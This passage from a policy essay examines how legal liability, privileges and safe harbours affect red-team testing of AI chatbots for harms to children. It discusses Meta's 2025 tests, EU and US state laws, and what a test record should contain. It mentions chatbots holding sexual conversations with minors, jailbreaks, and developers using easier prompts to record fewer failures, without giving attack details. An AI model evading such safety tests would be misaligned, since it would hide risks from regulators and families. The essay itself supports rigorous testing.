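The national figures are worse. HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) compares two earlier reviews of hospital patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. In 2008, when the first patient safety organisations began work, 27% of these patients suffered some harm from their care, compared with 25% in 2018. The comparison has no control group, so harm might have risen without the Act. But if the privilege had transformed safety, the rate should have fallen by more than two percentage points in ten years.

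The Act was also supposed to let hospitals learn from one another through a national database. In 2022, only 3 of the 44 organisations known to work with hospitals sent it any data. The database received about 200,000 reports that year, while one organisation told HHS OIG that it collected 500,000 a year. Some hospitals didn't trust the privilege to hold up in court, or feared that the government would use the reports to punish them. Sending data was also expensive, the organisations defined harm differently, and hospitals got little useful analysis in return. OIG's review relied on a voluntary survey and interviews with only five organisations, four hospitals and some experts, so it can't show which reason mattered most.

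Confidentiality can't help with mistakes that nobody records. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found this problem in hospitals nearly two decades after Congress promised to protect their safety reports.

The privilege may also have harmed patients. Experts at a patient safety group told HHS OIG that hospitals might be reporting incidents to these organisations just to hide them from families. The inspector general did not establish whether the allegation was true. By March 2026, the department had carried out two of the four recommendations, on involving patients and on explaining how it protects the data. HHS OIG still listed the other two, on common definitions and better technology, as open.

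In 2004, by contrast, Florida voters gave patients a constitutional right to see a hospital's records of "adverse medical incidents". Justia's *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, Inc* (2017) explains that the right extends to incidents involving other patients, which lets someone suing over an injury look for a pattern.

A year after the vote, *The Unintended Consequences of Florida Medical Liability Legislation* (Barach, 2005) said that hospitals were already reporting fewer incidents. It said many doctors and nurses had orders not to discuss a mistake without a lawyer present and not to write down anything a plaintiff could use. Some hospitals had stopped the meetings where doctors review deaths and complications, and others were using made-up data in them.

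If accurate, Barach's account would be the clearest case of exposure in court damaging safety work. But he gave no figures and described part of his evidence as anecdotal. He strongly opposed the change, and he was a senior doctor at a Florida university that had spent more than $40 million on malpractice costs in 2004. Even by his account, hospitals mostly stopped talking and writing about mistakes. That is still a serious loss, because hospitals learn from mistakes mainly by discussing them.

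Hospitals then argued that the federal privilege overrode the Florida right. In 2017, the Florida Supreme Court rejected that argument for incident reports that state law already required. A Florida hospital can't make such a report secret by also sending it to a patient safety organisation.

### Pilots' reports and pollution audits

Aviation is the usual example of protected reporting that works. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to send accounts of their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend a pilot's licence, pays for the system but doesn't run it. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

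The scheme has collected a huge number of reports, and Florida copied it for near misses in hospitals, as Barach notes. But it is hard to say how much safer the scheme has made flying, because aircraft, training and traffic control all improved over the same decades, and voluntary reports can't show how often a mistake happens. The scheme mainly protects individuals from the FAA, and it gives an airline no general right to keep its own safety tests from passengers who sue.

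A separate federal law forbids anyone to use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in a lawsuit for damages. The Board investigates crashes to prevent more of them, and the ban keeps it from becoming an expert witness for one side. Families can read the Board's published conclusion about the probable cause, but they can't show it to a jury. The ban doesn't cover the separate factual reports by the Board's investigators. Of the protections in these five fields, this one harms victims and the public the least.

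Companies that audit their own pollution have a problem much closer to an AI developer's, because they look for violations that nobody else may know about. Starting in 1993, about half of the American states passed laws to encourage such audits. Some made the audit report privileged, while others gave companies immunity from penalties for violations they found, disclosed and fixed. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed the privilege, arguing that it hid evidence from regulators and the public. From 1995, it offered reduced penalties for disclosure instead.

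Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, studied which facilities reported their own violations to the EPA under that policy. Facilities were more likely to do so if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement, and if they had immunity for what they disclosed. Like the hospital data, this suggests that the threat of a penalty has a large influence on what organizations do. But the number of disclosures doesn't measure how many audits facilities carried out, let alone how much they polluted. Evans, Liu and Stafford (2011), in *Do environmental audits improve long-term compliance?*, found no significant long-run effect of self-audits on compliance among manufacturers in Michigan.

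Immunity and privilege also affect victims differently. Immunity lowers a company's penalty only if it tells the regulator what it found, while a privilege lets the company keep the finding to itself, so the people living next to the plant may never learn of it.

### Why chatbots may be different

Most of these industries have a specialised body that receives safety information whether or not anybody sues. Carmakers must tell NHTSA about safety defects, and companies can report pollution violations to the EPA. No American regulator has a comparable role for chatbots that talk to children. If lawsuits led developers to document less, no agency would have its own records to consult. If a privilege kept developers' tests out of court, families and state attorneys general could lose their main way of finding out about those tests.

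Other evidence is also harder to get for chatbots. An injured patient has a medical record, and investigators can examine the wreckage of a crash, but a developer usually holds the full log of a chatbot's conversations. Outsiders can test a chatbot that is on the market, but not one that its developer has withheld or replaced.

The reporting schemes in medicine and aviation also deal with a different fear, which is that reporting will damage the reporter's own career. A pilot who admits a mistake could lose a licence, and a doctor who criticises a colleague could lose referrals. A red teamer has less to lose personally because the mistakes being reported are a machine's. The developer is the one with a reason to hold back, and protecting individual employees does little to change how much testing a company decides to pay for.

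A developer also has more control than a hospital over how many failures it records. A hospital can only choose whether to record the harm its patients suffer, while a developer worried about legal exposure can ask its red team for fewer or easier prompts, which leaves fewer failures to record. The finding that legal exposure seldom stopped people from testing may therefore be too reassuring for AI.

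Even the cybersecurity interviews, the closest comparison, are an imperfect one, because a breach is expensive for the company, whereas most of the harm from a chatbot's sexual conversation with a 13-year-old falls on the child and her family.

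## Which rules require testing, and which would protect it?

If the law requires a developer to test its chatbot and keep the results, the developer can't protect itself by not testing. As of December 2026, most such rules concern catastrophes such as a biological attack rather than conversations with children. California will require chatbot operators to assess the risks to children before a release, but not until July 2027.

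### Laws about the most powerful models

The European Union has the most direct rule. Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, companies that provide general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The duty has applied since 2 August 2025 and covers only the most capable models, whose effects on public health, safety or fundamental rights could spread across the EU market. According to Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, providers should test in particular before they first put a model on the market, and may use their own staff or independent outsiders.

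The duty applies to the model, not to each chatbot that a company builds on it. A provider could test thoroughly whether its model helps people make weapons but hardly look at how a flirtatious persona treats a 13-year-old. European regulators can ask for the documentation, but the duty to write it doesn't make it privileged in an American court, so a plaintiff in Santa Fe could still request it from the developer.

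California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they assess catastrophic risk, and summarise the results when they release a new model. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

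A "catastrophic risk" is one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example through a chemical weapon or an autonomous cyberattack. A chatbot that had separate sexual conversations with a thousand children would not meet that definition.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was much stricter about records. It would have required large developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to replicate the procedure, and to keep those records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. The governor then negotiated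 amendments and signed them on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The rewritten transparency section requires developers only to publish summaries of assessments and their results.

California and New York both exempt the risk reports that developers send to the government from public-records requests. This stops a newspaper from getting a report from the agency, but neither law bars a plaintiff from requesting the developer's copy in discovery, and both preserve people's rights under other laws. Only California's attorney general can collect penalties under SB 53, and the RAISE Act gives private citizens no right to sue, but a family suing for negligence could use a developer's tests as evidence. New York's new AI office must consider passing what it receives to the state's attorney general.

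### Laws about chatbots and children

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, doesn't require operators to test them. Since January 2026, operators have had to maintain a protocol to keep their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. That figure shows how often the safeguard worked but not how often it failed.

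California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) lets anyone injured by a violation sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A California Legislature analysis describes an earlier version that also required regular independent audits, but legislators dropped that requirement.

On 10 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. Most of its duties apply only to operators that let children use their chatbots, according to Eichen and Leong (2026) in *Adam's Law*. They expect the law to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as those sold as companions, so it may well apply to the Meta AI assistant.

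From 1 July 2027, an operator must perform and document a risk assessment before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), which reproduces the law, lists what the assessment must contain:

- a summary of the results of any evaluation for each type of harm, including physical harm and severe psychological harm
- a high-level description of the method, with any public benchmarks the operator consulted
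- an explanation if the operator used only public benchmarks
- any child-safety experts it consulted about new methods.

The operator must also take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds, and document them. The first independent audits of chatbots already on the market are due by 1 January 2029. Auditors must describe the tests used to check whether the operator's steps worked. Companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt from the audits until 2032.

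The public will see a high-level summary of each audit, and the attorney general will get a fuller one. The attorney general can demand the whole report "for cause", must keep it confidential, and may use it to enforce the law. An earlier draft would also have let qualified researchers study audit data, according to another analysis by the California Legislature, but the final law does not.

Adam's Law contains no rule on discovery or on what a jury may see. A developer might argue that if the report it sends to the attorney general is confidential, the developer's own copy should be too. That argument would be harder to make for the underlying tests, which existed before the audit.

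Children who suffer actual harm can sue over several of the law's safeguards, including the duty to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child. They can't sue just because an operator skipped its risk assessment, though public prosecutors can. In a child's lawsuit, the test results would be strong evidence of whether the operator's measures were reasonable.

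The penalties partly recreate the problem that test records can be used against the operator. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. If a violation affected 1,000 children, a test showing that the operator knew about the fault could help raise the maximum from $5 million to $15 million. But an operator that deliberately skipped the assessment to avoid such evidence would risk the higher penalty for that too.

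The law also has a gap that matters for a case like Meta's. The operator must complete the assessment before a chatbot reaches users, and must keep the documents its auditors need for as long as the chatbot is deployed, plus five years. If the operator tests a chatbot but cancels it before deployment, the law does not clearly require the operator to keep anything. Starting the retention period on the date of the test would close the gap.

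New Mexico has no comparable law. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists twelve states with companion-chatbot laws as of 1 September, and New Mexico is not among them. More states may follow, since state legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). In New Mexico, a developer's main legal reasons to test are currently the Unfair Practices Act and the risk of being found negligent. Meta also has to comply with Biedscheid's order.

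### The federal position

On 11 September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including Meta, to provide information about their chatbots. According to Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Issues Orders to Companies Providing AI Chatbots* (2025), the FTC asked how the companies approve characters and how they measure, test and monitor harm before and after deployment. It also asked what steps, "if any", they had taken to evaluate safety. The inquiry did not require new tests, so a company that had run none could truthfully say so.

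The orders may have made developers more willing to test, since having no tests to report would look bad. But the FTC may not tell parents soon what it learned. DLA Piper (2025) warned that the agency often takes years to publish a report from this kind of inquiry. In the meantime, plaintiffs can ask the companies for the same records.

The FTC inquiry is also relevant to Meta's claim in October 2025 that producing chatbot records for New Mexico was "entirely infeasible". Meta had received the FTC's request for information on a similar subject a month earlier, so it already had reason to find out which tests it had run and where it kept the records. But the two requests may have differed greatly in scope, and New Mexico, unlike the FTC, had a trial in February.

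A bipartisan Senate bill that Axios reported on in November 2025 would instead ban AI companions for minors. The ban would protect children only as well as companies could identify their ages, and would not by itself require anyone to test what happens when a child gets access anyway.

State laws also face a federal threat. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order of 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome. A successful court challenge could stop a state from enforcing its law, although the order itself can't repeal one.

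### When the test itself may be a crime

The obvious way to test whether an image generator will produce child sexual abuse material is to ask it for some. If it produces an image, the tester has helped to create illegal material and now possesses it.

Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly produce or possess child sexual abuse images, including computer-generated ones that look like a real child, and has traditionally had no general exception for safety research. A narrow defence to possession, which does not extend to production, covers someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. A red team that sent a faulty model hundreds of prompts could pass that limit within minutes. Prosecutors might never charge a tester who acted in good faith, but a company's lawyers can't rely on that.

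This risk mainly concerns images. If the product Meta tested in June 2025 produced only text, its testers faced much less risk under these laws. The risk is greater in a case like New Mexico's lawsuit over Grok, which concerns sexualised images.

Developers can test indirectly by checking whether the system refuses a request before generating anything. They can also check whether a model can produce both sexual images of adults and ordinary images of children, since such a model may be able to combine the two. But the first test doesn't show what the model would produce if someone got past the filter, and the second only suggests that a danger exists.

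In November 2025, the United Kingdom's government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test models directly for this material without committing an offence. The main advantage is that testers could find a fault before anyone used it to make images of a real child. The authorisation has to be narrow, though, or offenders could pass off their collections as research. It is unclear whether ministers have authorised any testers yet.

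The United States appears to have no equivalent federal scheme in force. Adam's Law requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from depicting children in sexual abuse material, but it provides that they don't have to violate federal law. A California operator therefore has to prevent such output but isn't free to test for it in the most direct way.

An exception for testers would also have to cover record-keeping. Engineers don't need the images to retest a fix. They could keep the prompt, the model version and a written description of the result, and follow a fixed procedure for reporting or destroying the image.

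### Protecting the records or publishing them

Legislators who want more testing could make test records privileged, create a safe harbour for developers who test and fix the problems they find, provide for confidential reports to a regulator, or require developers to publish their results.

A privilege would let testers write frankly and share their findings with everyone who could help, without a lawyer editing the report. It would also stop the record from adding to the developer's legal risk. Under a safe harbour, the developer would face lower penalties only if it repaired what it found. The earlier invented example shows the difference. In it, a test record raises the cost of a lawsuit from $100 million to $300 million, and a fix cuts the chance of a lawsuit from 20% to 10%.

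| Rule | Test and fix ($ million) | Test but no fix ($ million) | No test ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiffs can use the record | 10.1 | 18.5 | 6.0 |
| Privilege for the record | 4.1 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Safe harbour for developers that fix | 4.1 | 18.5 | 6.0 |

Under either protection, testing and fixing faults costs a developer less than not testing. But under a privilege, finding a fault and not fixing it costs only $0.5 million more than not testing, while under a safe harbour it remains very expensive.

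A privilege would also keep evidence from plaintiffs who may have no substitute for it. New Mexico would have lost Meta's dated account of what its testers found in June 2025. Meta's safety staff also objected in writing, but at a company where nobody did, the test results might be the only proof that managers knew about a danger. A family suing alone would be in a worse position than Torrez, who had investigators and years of discovery. Similar protection for hospitals has not clearly made patients safer. A narrower privilege could cover the testers' opinions and recommendations while leaving the prompts, responses and scores open to plaintiffs.

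It is hard to decide who qualifies for a safe harbour, because a developer could write easy prompts, fix the few faults they revealed and then claim protection. An independent party would need to set a minimum standard for the tests and check the repairs. Legislators could also limit the safe harbour to protection from civil penalties and punitive damages, so that a child injured after an inadequate fix could still get compensation. If Meta cancelled its product because of the tests, it would have a good claim to protection for that product, but it shouldn't get any for a released chatbot with the same fault.

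Confidential reporting gives a regulator a chance to act before a child gets hurt. A regulator that received test results from several developers could notice that their chatbots all did poorly in the same kind of conversation. It could also receive working jailbreaks that would be dangerous to publish. But parents would learn nothing unless the regulator acted, and a regulator without enough technical staff might not act on the reports.

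Confidentiality rules can also create a privilege unintentionally. A developer might cite California's rule on audit reports to invoke New Mexico's exception for confidential reports that a law requires. It is uncertain whether a Santa Fe court would apply that exception to another state's law, or to a report written by an auditor. Legislators could prevent the dispute by specifying that a report's confidentiality does not limit discovery of the developer's own tests.

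Publication is the best option for parents, who could learn about a fault before choosing a product. It could also help developers, because a company that had published a bad result would be much harder to accuse of hiding it.

Developers would quickly start using published failure rates in their marketing. The simplest way to lower a rate is to write easier prompts, and a developer with a demanding red team would look worse than a careless competitor. An outside body could reduce this problem by sending every chatbot the same unpublished prompts and replacing them regularly. Developers would still need their own red teams, because a shared test can't cover faults specific to each product.

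The most promising combination is probably a duty to test, full results for a regulator, public summaries, and lower penalties for developers that fix what they find. None of this requires making the records privileged, so plaintiffs could still obtain them, and they would be most damaging to developers that ignored their own results. The approach would depend on a regulator that can tell a serious test from a token one, which the United States does not yet have for chatbots and children.

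### What a good test record contains

Adam's Law requires only summaries and a "high-level" description of the method, so an operator could probably comply without stating how many prompts it used. New York's abandoned standard was better, because nobody can replicate a test without knowing the prompts, the model's settings and the grading rules.

A good record would have settled most of the public disputes about what Meta's June 2025 tests meant.

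| Entry | What it would have settled about Meta's tests |
|---|---|
| Product, model version, intended users, and whether the safety filters were on | Whether the AI characters or the public version of AI Studio were likely to have the same faults |
| Release status on the day of the test, with later changes dated | Whether McCoy was right that Meta had "deployed" the product |
| Number of prompts, who or what wrote them, the share that were plain requests, and the attempts per prompt | How precise the 66.8% figure was, and whether an ordinary teenager could have caused the same failures |
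| The policy in force, who or what graded the responses, and how often a second grader agreed | Whether grading errors distorted the rate, and whether romantic replies to children counted as failures |
| The launch decision, with its date, its reasons and who made it | Whether Meta cancelled the launch because of these results |
| Fixes, and a retest that includes new prompts | Whether Meta repaired the fault or left it in a model it used elsewhere |

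Release status is the easiest of these to record, and recording it would have resolved the most basic disagreement about the report. It needs its own dated entry because a product unreleased on the day of the test may reach the public a month later.

Managers should add the launch decision to the record when they make it, because an explanation written after a lawsuit begins looks like an argument for the defence. A routine entry from June 2025 might also have been admissible as a business record.

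The record should also include an estimate, based on chat logs, of how often children send such prompts. For an unreleased product, the developer could use logs from a similar chatbot. The record should then name that chatbot and explain how the developer decided which conversations resembled the test prompts.
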